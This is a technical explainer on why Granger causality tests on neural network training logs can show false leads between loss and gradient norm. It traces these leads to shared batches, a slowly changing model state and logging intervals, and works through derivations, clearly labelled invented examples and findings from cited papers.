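# How batch composition and logging intervals create false directed links between training metrics

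## What does a training log record, and what does it mean for one metric to Granger-cause another?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these values a little at a time until the network does some task well. Researchers track training with a log, a table in which each row records a few numbers, called metrics, for one stretch of training. Most logs include the loss and the gradient norm. The loss measures how badly the network did on some data, so lower is better. The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes as the parameters change.

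Loss and gradient norm both go up and down from row to row of the log, and researchers sometimes ask whether one leads the other. If gradient norm tends to rise shortly before loss does, it could serve as a warning, and perhaps it is part of the cause. Econometrics has a standard test for this kind of lead, the Granger causality test, which takes only a few lines of code to run on a training log. But the test can show a lead from gradient norm to loss even when gradient norm has no influence on loss. Such a result is a spurious directed link. Knowing exactly when each number in the log is computed helps explain how one could arise.

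### One training step, in order

A step means one update of the parameters. At step $t$ the training program does the following:

1. It draws a batch $B_t$, usually a small random sample of the training data.
2. It runs the network on that batch with the current parameters $\theta_t$ and computes the loss, $L_t = L(\theta_t; B_t)$.
3. It computes the gradient $g_t$, the vector of derivatives of that loss with respect to all the parameters. The length of this vector is the gradient norm, $G_t = \lVert g_t \rVert$.
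4. If the gradient norm exceeds a preset limit, the program scales the gradient down to the limit. This is clipping.
5. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, makes the update. In its plainest form this is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \hat g_t$, where $\hat g_t$ is the gradient after clipping and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move.

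PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm* clips gradients in place and returns their total norm, treating them all as a single vector. It computes that norm before scaling anything, so a program that logs the returned value is logging the unclipped norm. "Gradient norm" here means the unclipped norm unless the text says otherwise.

The word "step" is also used in more than one way. When a batch is too big for the machine's memory, the program can add up gradients over several smaller batches and then update the parameters once. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a software documentation page, describes a case with 8 examples per device and 4 rounds of accumulation, for an effective batch of 32. It labels the rounds "Step 1" to "Step 4", although the parameters change only after the last one. In this report, the four rounds together count as one step with one batch of 32.

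The program computes $L_t$ and $G_t$ from the same batch and the same parameters. It computes the loss first, but the loss value does not cause the gradient norm, just as a hill's height does not cause its slope. The program updates the parameters only after computing both, so the gradient at step $t$ cannot affect $L_t$, and the earliest loss it can affect is $L_{t+1}$.

### The real path from an update to the next loss

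There is, then, a genuine causal route from gradient norm to later loss, and its likely size and sign matter for everything that follows. Take the plain optimizer without clipping. For a small update, first-order calculus gives

$$L(\theta_{t+1}; B_{t+1}) \approx L(\theta_t; B_{t+1}) - \eta \, G_t \, G'_{t} \cos\varphi ,$$

where $G'_t$ is the gradient norm that the new batch would have had at the old parameters, and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two batches' gradients. Suppose that the learning rate is 0.01, both norms are 2 and the cosine is 0.1. The update then lowers the next loss by 0.004. If losses on different batches typically differ by 0.1 at fixed parameters, the effect of the update is one twenty-fifth of the ordinary scatter. These are invented numbers, and a different run could have a much larger effect, but they show why the real path can be hard to see from one step to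 the next.

When the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, a larger gradient norm makes the next loss *lower*, which conflicts with reading a high gradient norm as a warning. A larger norm raises the next loss only if the gradients point against each other or the step overshoots. Overshooting comes from the curvature of the loss, which adds a term that grows with the square of the step length and that the formula above leaves out. Overshooting can happen, especially at high learning rates, but claiming that it did requires separate evidence.

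Clipping and the choice of optimizer also weaken the route. Once the norm exceeds the clipping limit, the plain optimizer moves the parameters the same distance however large the norm is. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so the update does not grow in proportion to the current norm, and one unusual gradient affects updates for many steps.

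A log can give some idea of how well the updates worked. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) compares the loss decrease over a window with the decrease that the same gradient magnitudes would have produced if every step had been perfectly aligned. The actual decrease comes from the loss curve, and the ideal decrease is calculated from the learning rate and gradient norm recorded at each step. Because the calculation does not use directions in parameter space, a poor ratio between the two does not show whether the gradients disagreed or the steps overshot. The calculation also requires a record of every step, which many logs do not have.

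### What a row of the log holds

Programs often write a row only every 10 or 100 steps. The number of steps between two rows is the logging interval, $m$. When $m$ is above 1, the program has to reduce $m$ values of each metric to one. It can record the mean over all the steps in the interval, called an averaged metric, or only the value at the final step, called a last-step metric.

Economists face the same choice when they record, for example, a household's spending over a month or its bank balance on the last day. Breitung and Swanson (2001), in *Temporal Aggregation and Causality in Multiple Time Series Models*, use the standard names for the two cases. A flow variable is summed or averaged over successive periods, while a stock variable is "skip-sampled", so the analyst sees only every $k$-th value.

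The table uses six invented training steps to show what a training log leaves out. Batch difficulty is how much higher or lower the loss on a batch is than the loss on a typical batch, given the same parameters.

| Step | Batch difficulty | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | typical | 2.50 | 1.0 |
| 2 | hard | 2.70 | 1.4 |
| 3 | typical | 2.48 | 1.0 |
| 4 | typical | 2.46 | 0.9 |
| 5 | typical | 2.45 | 1.0 |
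| 6 | hard | 2.65 | 1.4 |

With a logging interval of 3, the same run shrinks to two rows:

| Steps | Loss, averaged | Loss, last step | Gradient norm, averaged | Gradient norm, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2.56 | 2.48 | 1.13 | 1.0 |
| 4–6 | 2.52 | 2.65 | 1.10 | 1.4 |

The hard batch at step 2 doesn't appear in the last-step columns. It raised the mean in the averaged columns, but a reader can't tell from them which step it was. From one row to the next, averaged loss fell while last-step loss rose. A log that paired averaged loss with last-step gradient norm would show loss falling while gradient norm jumped by 40 percent, even though both metrics peaked together on each hard batch.

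The log also loses information about the order of events. Suppose that a change in one metric affects the other one step later. With $m = 3$, the cause and effect fall in the same row two times out of three, and with $m = 100$, they do so 99 times out of 100. In those cases, the log doesn't show which came first.

Real logs can combine several kinds of summary. For each logging period, the diagnostics in *The Order Is The Message* (2026) store the mean loss, the mean gradient norm and the maximum gradient norm, which is neither an average nor a last-step value. They also store the correlation between each step's loss and the next step's, which many logs omit and which will be useful later.

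### Forecasting one row from the rows before it

A test of whether one metric leads another needs a model of how the metrics normally move. The trend is the long-run drift, such as the gradual fall of the loss. Persistence is how strongly a deviation from the trend carries over from one step to the next. If 90 percent of a deviation carries over at each step, about 35 percent is left after ten steps, but if only 30 percent carries over, about 3 percent is left after three. White noise is a series with no persistence, whose values have mean zero, constant variance and no correlation across time.

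The usual model is a vector autoregression, or VAR, which forecasts every metric from the recent past of all of them. With two metrics and one lag it reads

$$L_t = c_1 + a_{11} L_{t-1} + a_{12} G_{t-1} + u_t$$
$$G_t = c_2 + a_{21} L_{t-1} + a_{22} G_{t-1} + v_t .$$

The innovations, $u_t$ and $v_t$, are the part of each metric that the past of both does not predict. Lütkepohl's *Vector autoregressive models* describes them as one-step-ahead forecast errors, allows trend terms in each equation, and estimates the model by ordinary least squares, one equation at a time. The online textbook chapter *Vector autoregressions*, from OTexts, recommends taking differences between successive values when a series is not stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour changes over time. Training loss usually needs some such treatment. The chapter also notes that the innovations are white noise over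 time but may be correlated with each other at the same step. This correlation, or same-step coupling, is normal for loss and gradient norm because a hard batch tends to raise both at once.

### Granger causality and its test

The definition comes from Granger (1969), *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*. One series Granger-causes a second if predicting the second from the past of both series gives a lower error variance than predicting it from its own past alone. In the VAR above, gradient norm Granger-causes loss if $a_{12}$ is not zero.

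To test this with $p$ lags, an analyst fits two regressions. The restricted one predicts loss from its own past:

$$L_t = \alpha_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \alpha_i L_{t-i} + e_t .$$

The unrestricted one adds the past of gradient norm:

$$L_t = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \beta_i L_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \gamma_i G_{t-i} + u_t .$$

The null hypothesis is that every $\gamma_i$ is zero. If $RSS_R$ and $RSS_U$ are the sums of squared errors of the two regressions, and $T$ is the number of rows used in the fit, the test statistic is

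$$F = \frac{(RSS_R - RSS_U)/p}{RSS_U/(T-2p-1)} .$$

*Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (2025) uses this form to test whether the volume of online discussion leads labor-market measures. Under the null hypothesis, $F$ follows an F-distribution with $p$ and $T-2p-1$ degrees of freedom, and the analyst rejects the null when $F$ is large.

For example, with 200 rows and two lags, if adding gradient norm reduces the squared errors from 10.0 to 9.4, $F$ is about 6.2, well above the 5 percent threshold of about 3.0. With 20,000 rows, a reduction of only 0.03 percent would reach the threshold. Training logs can easily be that long, so a significant result may describe a lead too weak to be useful.

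The $F$ statistic also ignores the sign of the $\gamma_i$. The real path through a well-behaved update lowers the next loss, so it does not explain a positive coefficient. The column order is also worth checking, because the Python function in statsmodels tests whether the *second* column Granger-causes the first, and swapping the columns reverses the claim.

Granger separately defined instantaneous causality, which is present if the current value of one series improves the prediction of the other's current value beyond what all past information provides. In a VAR this amounts to correlated innovations, and Pfaff's *causality* function in R tests for it separately from lagged causality. Instantaneous causality has no direction, so if loss instantaneously causes gradient norm, the reverse is also true.

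This affects how strongly a one-way result supports a causal claim. Sørensen (2005) remarks in the lecture notes *Granger Causality* that the case for real causation is stronger when there is no instantaneous causality, because each innovation then seems to belong to its own series. Loss and gradient norm will rarely meet that condition, since every batch affects both.

### Why the variables and the time unit matter

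Granger causality is about prediction, and it holds only relative to the series in the model. Granger warned that omitting a third series that drives both of the others can produce "spurious causality." Carlos-Sandberg and Clack (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Trivariate Granger Causality to Test Criteria and Data Errors*, simulated such a case. One random series drives a second series after one time step and a third after two. The second has no effect on the third, but its past helps forecast the third because it contains the same shock one step earlier. If the driver was recorded, adding it to both regressions can expose the false link.

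This has misled economists. Sørensen recounts how Christopher Sims became famous for a 1972 paper in which money Granger-caused output but not the reverse. Sims later showed that this conclusion did not hold once interest rates were included in the system.

The time unit is just as important. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) explains that rain affects the runoff from a small watershed within hours, so the influence is instantaneous in daily data and a test on lagged values can miss it. Granger noted that when an analyst samples series only every second period, a true one-period lag can look like instantaneous causality, and that with a long enough sampling period, a one-way mechanism can look like feedback in both directions. In a training log the time unit is the row, so "one lag" means one step if the program logs every step and 100 steps if it logs every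 hundredth.

### Four explanations for the same lead

Suppose, then, that a researcher runs the test on a log and finds that gradient norm leads loss. What might have produced this?

The lead could reflect a real causal effect, in which the size of the gradient affects the update, which changes the parameters and so changes the next loss. If so, intervening on the size of the gradient should change later losses.

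A false directed link between loss and gradient norm could come from the batch they share. Each batch moves both metrics at the same step, and this coupling might make one metric appear to lead the other across rows of the log.

A false link can also arise because the state of the model and optimizer changes gradually and shifts all the metrics over many steps. If gradient norm measures that state with less noise than loss does, or responds to it sooner, past values of gradient norm will help forecast loss without influencing it.

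The recording rule could also be responsible. Averaging, skipping steps, or recording the two metrics differently changes which steps each row contains, and therefore what can be predicted from one row about the next. Several of these causes can operate in the same log. For example, a slowly changing state can create persistence while the batches couple the metrics, and the logging interval determines how the two effects combine.

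## Why do loss and gradient norm rise and fall together within a step?

A hard batch tends to raise loss and gradient norm at the same step because both depend on how wrong the network's predictions are. The link is strong for some examples and weak for others, and a batch contains both kinds.

### One example

Most image classifiers and language models train on a loss called softmax cross-entropy. The network's last layer produces a score, or logit, $z_k$ for every possible answer $k$. For a language model, the possible answers are tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer $c$:

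$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j} .$$

The derivative of $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$. The term $-z_c$ adds $-1$ for the correct answer and nothing for the others. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k ,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other one. In other words, the gradient at the logits is the prediction minus the target.

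A network that chooses between two classes needs only one logit, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that logit has size $1 - p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. Since $p_c = e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss, this size equals $1 - e^{-\ell}$ and depends only on the loss.

| Loss | Probability of the correct answer | Size of the gradient at the logit | Slope of that size against loss |
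|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The gradient norm grows almost one for one with the loss on easy examples but barely grows on hard ones, where doubling the loss from 3 to 6 raises the norm by only about 5 percent.

With more than two classes, the loss no longer exactly determines the size of the gradient. The length of the vector $p - y$ lies between $1 - p_c$ and about 1.41 times that value. It is longest when one wrong class has all the remaining probability, so a confident mistake has a larger gradient than an unsure one with the same loss.

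The logged gradient norm covers all the parameters. The chain rule relates their gradients to the gradient with respect to the logits. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) derives the gradient for a language model's output embeddings, the last-layer vectors that represent each token. For token $k$, it is the error $p_k - y_k$ times $h$, the vector that the last layer receives from the layers before it. For earlier layers, the chain rule multiplies the error by the derivatives of every layer in between. Those multipliers depend on the input and the current parameters and can exceed 1, so two examples with the same loss can have very different gradient norms.

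### Measurements on single examples and tokens

In *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training*, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2017) wanted to train mostly on the examples with the largest gradients. Computing each example's gradient norm is slow, so they proposed using the loss as a faster substitute. To check this, they computed the exact gradient norm and the loss for the first 20,000 examples of training, and plotted the losses in order of gradient norm. On every dataset they plotted, examples with a high gradient norm also had a high loss. But on Penn Treebank, a word-prediction dataset, some examples had a high loss and a very low gradient norm. They attributed this to the tanh function inside their recurrent network, which can be nearly flat even when the network's output is wrong. Where tanh is nearly flat, one of the chain-rule multipliers is close to zero, which makes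 the gradient small.

They also normalized the gradient norm within each batch, because the size of the network's weights changes during training. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the plots compare examples within the same batch, whereas a training log compares whole batches.

In *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), Katharopoulos and Fleuret were more pessimistic about the loss as a substitute for gradient norm than they had been a year earlier. They trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-100 dataset and drew 1,024 images from it at random. Every 3,000 updates, they compared the probability of picking each image in proportion to its loss with the probability of picking it in proportion to its gradient norm. The two agreed only where gradients were very small. Over 16,384 points, the squared errors summed to 0.017 for the loss and 0.002 for a different substitute,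 based on the gradient at the inputs to the final activation function.

The 2017 argument that loss and gradient norm put examples in the same order used the derivative with respect to the output probability, whose size, $1/p_c = e^{\ell}$, keeps growing with the loss. The derivative with respect to the logit has size $1 - e^{-\ell}$, which levels off as the loss grows. This helps explain why the view changed in 2018, when Katharopoulos and Fleuret argued that a loss near zero implies a small gradient but a large loss is a poor guide to the gradient's size. They also found that the last-layer gradient tracked the full gradient norm almost perfectly, and suggested that normalization inside the network keeps the other multipliers similar across examples. The Penn Treebank exceptions came from a different kind of network, so this pattern may not hold everywhere.

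Some newer evidence comes from language models, mostly about single tokens. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its own answers. It reports that the gradient norm over all of the model's parameters is roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability. If the token's loss is minus its log-probability, this is again $1 - e^{-\ell}$. *GMTS* (2026), also on reinforcement learning, examines two answers from training step 100. It finds that the size of a token's log-probability gradient rises with the entropy of the model's prediction, roughly in a straight line when both are on log scales. Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, so tokens the model is unsure about tend to have larger gradients.

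*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers 1.18 million tokens from one step of distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. Low-probability tokens accounted for a larger share of the total gradient size. Part of this result follows from the formula used to calculate each gradient, which already contains the factor "one minus the token's probability". The rest is that large gaps between student and teacher were also more common at those tokens.

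Both kinds of training differ from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Neither shows what happens when a program averages over a whole batch.

### From examples to a batch

The batch loss is the average of the example losses. The batch gradient is the average of the example gradients, but these are vectors, so gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. Two examples with gradients of length 1 in opposite directions give a batch gradient of zero, whatever their losses.

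Write each example's gradient as $g_i = \mu + e_i$, where $\mu$ is the true gradient, meaning the average over all the data, and $e_i$ is that example's deviation from it. Let $V$ be the average squared length of the deviations, which is the per-example gradient variance summed over all parameters. If the program draws $B$ examples independently, the deviations of different examples cancel on average when the squared norm is expanded. That leaves

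$$\mathbb{E}\,G^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{V}{B} .$$

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) uses this formula to estimate how noisy gradients are. Suppose $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ is 0.04 and $V$ is 40. With a batch of 100, the expected squared norm is 0.44, nearly all of it from scatter between examples, and the typical gradient norm is about 0.66. With a batch of 10,000, the expected squared norm is 0.044, most of it from the true gradient, and the typical norm is about 0.21.

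This is an average over batches, and coupling is about the differences between them. The same expansion gives the covariance of the batch loss and the squared gradient norm at fixed parameters. Dividing by the variance of the batch loss gives the slope, or how much the squared norm rises on average for each unit of extra batch loss:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ \mu \cdot g_i) + \tfrac{1}{B}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ \lVert e_i \rVert^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell_i)} .$$

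The term with $\mu \cdot g_i$ is positive if high-loss examples have gradients with larger components along the true gradient, and it does not shrink as the batch grows. The term with $\lVert e_i \rVert^2$ is positive if high-loss examples have more scattered gradients, but it shrinks as the batch grows.

In a made-up mixture that illustrates the scatter part, easy examples have a loss of 2 and a gradient variance of 20, while hard examples have a loss of 6 and a gradient variance of 100. Both kinds have the same average gradient, with squared length 0.1.

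| Batch size | Share of hard examples | Batch loss | Expected squared norm | Typical gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2.4 | 0.380 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 20% | 2.8 | 0.460 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2.4 | 0.1028 | 0.321 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 2.8 | 0.1036 | 0.322 |

The same change in the mixture raises the gradient norm by 10 percent in the small batch and by less than half a percent in the large one. If the program samples at random, such a change is also much rarer in a large batch, because the share of hard examples has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.3 points with 10,000.

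Loss and gradient norm can stay coupled even when the batch is large. Suppose the average gradient has length 0.3 for easy examples and 0.6 for hard ones, in the same direction, and the batch is large enough to ignore scatter. Going from 10 to 20 percent hard examples then raises the norm from 0.33 to 0.36, or 9 percent, however large the batch is. If the hard examples are random text with nothing to learn, their average gradient might be close to zero. The same increase in hard examples would then lower the norm from 0.27 to 0.24 while the loss rose. A larger batch makes both metrics steadier, but the mixture of examples determines the strength and direction of their coupling.

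In language models, the mix of tokens in a batch can matter as well as the mix of documents. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits the batch gradient for one token in the last layer into two contributions. One comes from the probability the model assigns to the token at every position in the batch, and the other from the positions where the token is the correct answer. For a rare token early in training, the second contribution often dominates. If such a token appears four times in a batch instead of twice, in similar contexts, its part of the gradient roughly doubles. The batch loss is also likely to rise, since rare tokens are usually hard to predict.

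Batches with the same average loss can have different average gradient sizes. For an average loss of 1, the two-class formula gives an average gradient size at the logits of 0.63 if every token has a loss of 1, but 0.43 if half the tokens have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 2.

The balance between scatter and true gradient also shifts during training. McCandlish and colleagues call the ratio $V/\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ the simple noise scale. When the batch size equals this ratio, scatter and true gradient contribute equally to the squared gradient norm. They found that the noise scale increases as the loss falls. At a fixed batch size, scatter therefore makes up a growing share of the squared norm, and the coupling between loss and gradient norm may change over the run.

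Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, measured per-example gradient norms in a language model with 111 million parameters. Midway through training, they restarted the run with different learning rates and batch sizes. The noise scale responded to the learning rate roughly as the theory of McCandlish and colleagues predicts, but not to the batch size, so it is risky to infer the noise scale for one setup from a measurement in another. The noise scale also leaves out the loss, so it is not enough to calculate the coupling between loss and gradient norm.

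### Repeated text in OLMo 2

The formula for the squared norm assumes independently sampled examples, and repeated text can break this assumption badly. The sum of 100 deviations of length 1 has a length of about 10 if they point in unrelated directions, but 100 if they all point the same way.

OLMo 2 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The previous version, OLMo-0424, had sudden spikes in its loss and, even more often, in its gradient norm. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports many long sequences of repeated n-grams in batches where spikes occurred, where an n-gram is any run of 1 to 13 tokens.

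To deal with this, they removed every document containing a sequence of 32 or more repeated n-grams when preparing the data. They also made the training program detect these sequences as it loaded the data and mask them, which means leaving them out of the loss calculation. In a comparison of two runs, the run with masking had far fewer gradient spikes, although some remained. Masking had no effect on a separate problem, a slow growth in the gradient norm over the run.

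This is better evidence that batch content can cause gradient spikes than finding odd text in a bad batch, because the developers changed what counted toward the loss and the gradient norm responded. It does not measure the correlation between loss and gradient norm, and two runs are too few to show how much the benefit would vary.

The same text also did not always cause trouble. Walsh and colleagues made three observations:

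- A sequence could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data.
- A sequence could cause a spike with one ordering of the data but not after the developers reshuffled it.
- A sequence that appeared in a spiking batch could also appear in other batches that did not spike.

The difference between model sizes suggests that the network matters as well as the text. The other two observations are harder to interpret. Reshuffling changes both the parameters the model has when it reaches a sequence and the other text in the batch, and so does repeating a sequence later in the run. Separating the two effects would require running the same batch through different versions of the model, or running different batches through the same version.

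Changing the initialization, meaning the parameters' starting values, also greatly reduced spikes. The developers tested this in a run that they made spike quickly, mainly by shortening the warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises. They counted a gradient norm as a spike if it was at least seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 values. The new initialization cut these spikes from 0.40 percent of values to 0.03 percent, and the loss spikes disappeared.

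Batch size may explain why gradient spikes were more common than loss spikes. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model used batches of 1,024 sequences, so a single sequence with a loss 5 above normal would raise the batch loss by only about 0.005, which is easy to miss. Averaging also divides that sequence's gradient by 1,024, but an extreme enough gradient could still dominate the batch gradient. The developers did not report gradient norms for single sequences, so this is only a possible explanation.

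### Random noise and the role of the model

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled study of bad data in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They added random tokens to a clean subset of the data for Meta's Llama 4 models. They varied the share of noise, the set of tokens the noise came from, and the model size, from 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. For each setting, they trained 20 models with different random seeds.

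A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps. No runs on clean data diverged. With a 540-million-parameter model, no runs diverged at 30 percent noise and all of them did at 70 percent. Deeper models diverged more easily. With a 35-layer, 2.5-billion-parameter model, 3 of 20 runs diverged at only 5 percent noise.

The seed alone could also determine whether a run diverged. Of four example runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15 percent noise, two diverged, and one of the other two had loss spikes but quickly recovered. Zhang and colleagues prevented divergence without cleaning the data by adding QK-layernorm, which normalizes some of the quantities inside the model's attention layers. This stopped every divergence, even at 70 percent noise.

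Noise drawn from only five tokens caused more divergences than noise drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000, even though it is much easier to predict. The lowest possible average loss on a uniformly random token is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, with five choices, and $\ln 200{,}000$, or about 12.2, with the full vocabulary. So text with a higher loss does not necessarily disrupt training more.

These results add controlled evidence that the effect of a piece of data depends on the model that trains on it. They concern long-lasting failures in runs that each had a constant share of noise, and do not measure how loss and gradient norm move together from one batch to the next.

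### Measuring the coupling in a particular run

Batch difficulty therefore depends on both the batch and the model's parameters. A researcher cannot expect a document's difficulty score to apply to another model, or to the same model 50,000 steps later. This also complicates remedies such as skipping a bad batch, because skipping it changes the parameters and so can change the difficulty of every later batch.

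Researchers also need to measure the strength of the coupling in each run. If the log covers every step, they can fit the VAR from the previous section and calculate the correlation between the innovations in loss and gradient norm. A correlation of 0.6 would mean that the two innovations share 36 percent of their variance. Separate estimates for early and late training are useful because the noise scale changes. Plotting the innovations also helps, because a few spikes can produce most of a correlation. The correlation describes only what happens within a step. Whether the coupling can make one metric appear to lead the other depends on what carries over to the next step, including any tendency for hard batches to follow each other.

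## Can batch difficulty create a directed link when every step is logged?

Batch difficulty can make gradient norm appear to lead loss even when every step is logged and hard batches come at random. This happens if the slow state, the gradually changing condition of the model and optimizer, also affects both metrics, and if the relative effects of batch difficulty and the slow state are different for gradient norm than for loss.

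### A model in which neither metric influences the other

Let $s_t$ be the effect of the slow state on loss at step $t$, and $d_t$ the difficulty of the batch, both measured as deviations from trend. Then suppose that

$$L_t = s_t + d_t, \qquad G_t = c\,s_t + k\,d_t + e_t, \qquad s_t = b\,s_{t-1} + w_t .$$

Here $b$ is the persistence of the slow state, and $d_t$, $e_t$ and $w_t$ are independent white noise. Gradient norm rises by $c$ when the slow state raises loss by 1, and by $k$ when the batch does. Neither loss nor gradient norm appears in the other's equation, so any lead between them is spurious.

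Now regress loss on the previous step's loss and gradient norm. Write $\sigma_s^2$, $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variances of $s$, $d$ and $e$. Only the slow state carries over, so the covariance of $L_t$ with $L_{t-1}$ is $b\sigma_s^2$ and its covariance with $G_{t-1}$ is $bc\sigma_s^2$. Within a step, the variance of loss is $\sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2$, the variance of gradient norm is $c^2\sigma_s^2+k^2\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2$, and their covariance is $c\sigma_s^2+k\sigma_d^2$. The usual least-squares formula for two predictors gives the coefficient on past gradient norm:

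$$\frac{(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2)\,bc\sigma_s^2-(c\sigma_s^2+k\sigma_d^2)\,b\sigma_s^2}{\Delta} = \frac{b\,\sigma_s^2\,\sigma_d^2\,(c-k)}{\Delta},$$

$$\Delta = \sigma_s^2\sigma_d^2(c-k)^2+\sigma_e^2(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2).$$

The coefficient is zero if the slow state has no persistence, if all batches are equally difficult, or if $c$ equals $k$. In the last case, gradient norm is a rescaled copy of loss with extra noise, so it adds nothing to the forecast.

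The reverse regression predicts gradient norm. The only predictable part of the next gradient norm is $c$ times the slow state, so its coefficients are $c$ times those in the loss regression. The one on past loss is

$$\frac{c\,b\,\sigma_s^2\,\left[\sigma_e^2+k(k-c)\,\sigma_d^2\right]}{\Delta}.$$

The table uses $b = 0.95$ and sets all three variances to 1. The explained share is the fraction of a metric's variance that the regression predicts, first from the metric's own previous value and then from the previous values of both metrics.

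| $c$ | $k$ | Coefficient on past gradient norm, predicting loss | Explained share of loss | Coefficient on past loss, predicting gradient norm | Explained share of gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.32 | 0.226 → 0.301 | 0.95 | 0.025 → 0.100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.226 → 0.226 | 0.48 | 0.100 → 0.150 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.226 → 0.301 | 0.32 | 0.226 → 0.301 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.226 → 0.301 | 0 | 0.401 → 0.401 |

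In the first row, each metric appears to lead the other. With 200 log entries, the $F$ statistic for gradient norm leading loss would be around 21, above the 5 percent significance threshold of about 3.9.

The coefficient in that row is negative because gradient norm helps distinguish between two causes of a high last loss. Suppose that loss was 2 above trend. If the slow state raised it, gradient norm should have been about 2 above trend, and most of the extra loss will remain at the next step. If a hard batch raised it, gradient norm should have been about 4 above trend, and the extra loss will disappear when the batch changes. The regression forecasts a next loss 1.27 above trend in the first case and 0.63 in the second. The higher gradient norm predicts a lower next loss but doesn't cause it.

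This is awkward for anyone hoping to recognize a real effect by its sign, since a well-behaved update would also produce a negative coefficient.

The last row is the most misleading. Gradient norm leads loss with a positive sign, loss does not lead gradient norm, and loss's own past drops out of the loss regression. A researcher could easily mistake this for an early warning signal. The reverse link is exactly zero only when $k(c-k)\sigma_d^2=\sigma_e^2$, which would be a coincidence in a real run, but if the two sides were close, the link would still be too weak to detect.

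### Longer histories help, but not enough

Granger's definition uses the whole past of each series, but the table uses only one lag. More lags of loss help separate the slow state from batch difficulty, since the difficulties of several batches partly cancel. The Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, gives the best possible forecasts in this model. For the first row of the table, the whole past of loss explains 0.344 of the variance in the next loss, and adding the whole past of gradient norm raises this to 0.377. For the next gradient norm, adding the past of loss to the past of gradient norm raises the explained share from 0.078 to 0.126.

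In this example, a one-lag test overstates the lead from gradient norm to loss by more than a factor of two, but some of that lead would remain with any number of lags. Even if we knew the previous slow state exactly, we could explain only 0.451 of the variance in the next loss, because the next batch is unpredictable.

### Errors in variables

Econometricians study this problem as errors in variables, where the analyst has only noisy measurements of each series. In *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors-in-Variables, Linear Transformations, and Subsampling*, Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2018) start with two series in which the first does not Granger-cause the second, then add noise to each. Noise on the first series alone cannot create a false link from it to the second, but noise on the second generally can.

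In their worked example, the second series affects the first after one step, and the first does not affect the second. Adding white noise with a variance of 0.75 to the second series, which has a variance of 1.25, makes the first series Granger-cause the noisy second series. This happens because the first series contains traces of the second's earlier shocks without the added noise, so its past helps separate the real part of the noisy series from the noise.

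For a training log, batch difficulty is the noise on loss. The formula agrees with the rule of Anderson and colleagues that gradient norm does not lead loss if $\sigma_d^2$ is zero, however noisy gradient norm is. But their theorems assume that the errors on the two series are independent and that neither clean series is an exact multiple of the other. Both assumptions fail here, so the coefficients needed a separate derivation.

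Errors are independent when $k = 0$, the third row of the table, where a hard batch raises loss but does not change gradient norm. A false link appears even then, so it does not require same-step coupling. As $k$ rises from zero, the coupling first weakens the link from gradient norm to loss, then cancels it at $k = c$, and then makes it negative. A strong correlation within a step therefore does not by itself imply a strong false lead. The difference between $c$ and $k$ matters more, and $c$ could be negative if gradient norm grows while loss falls.

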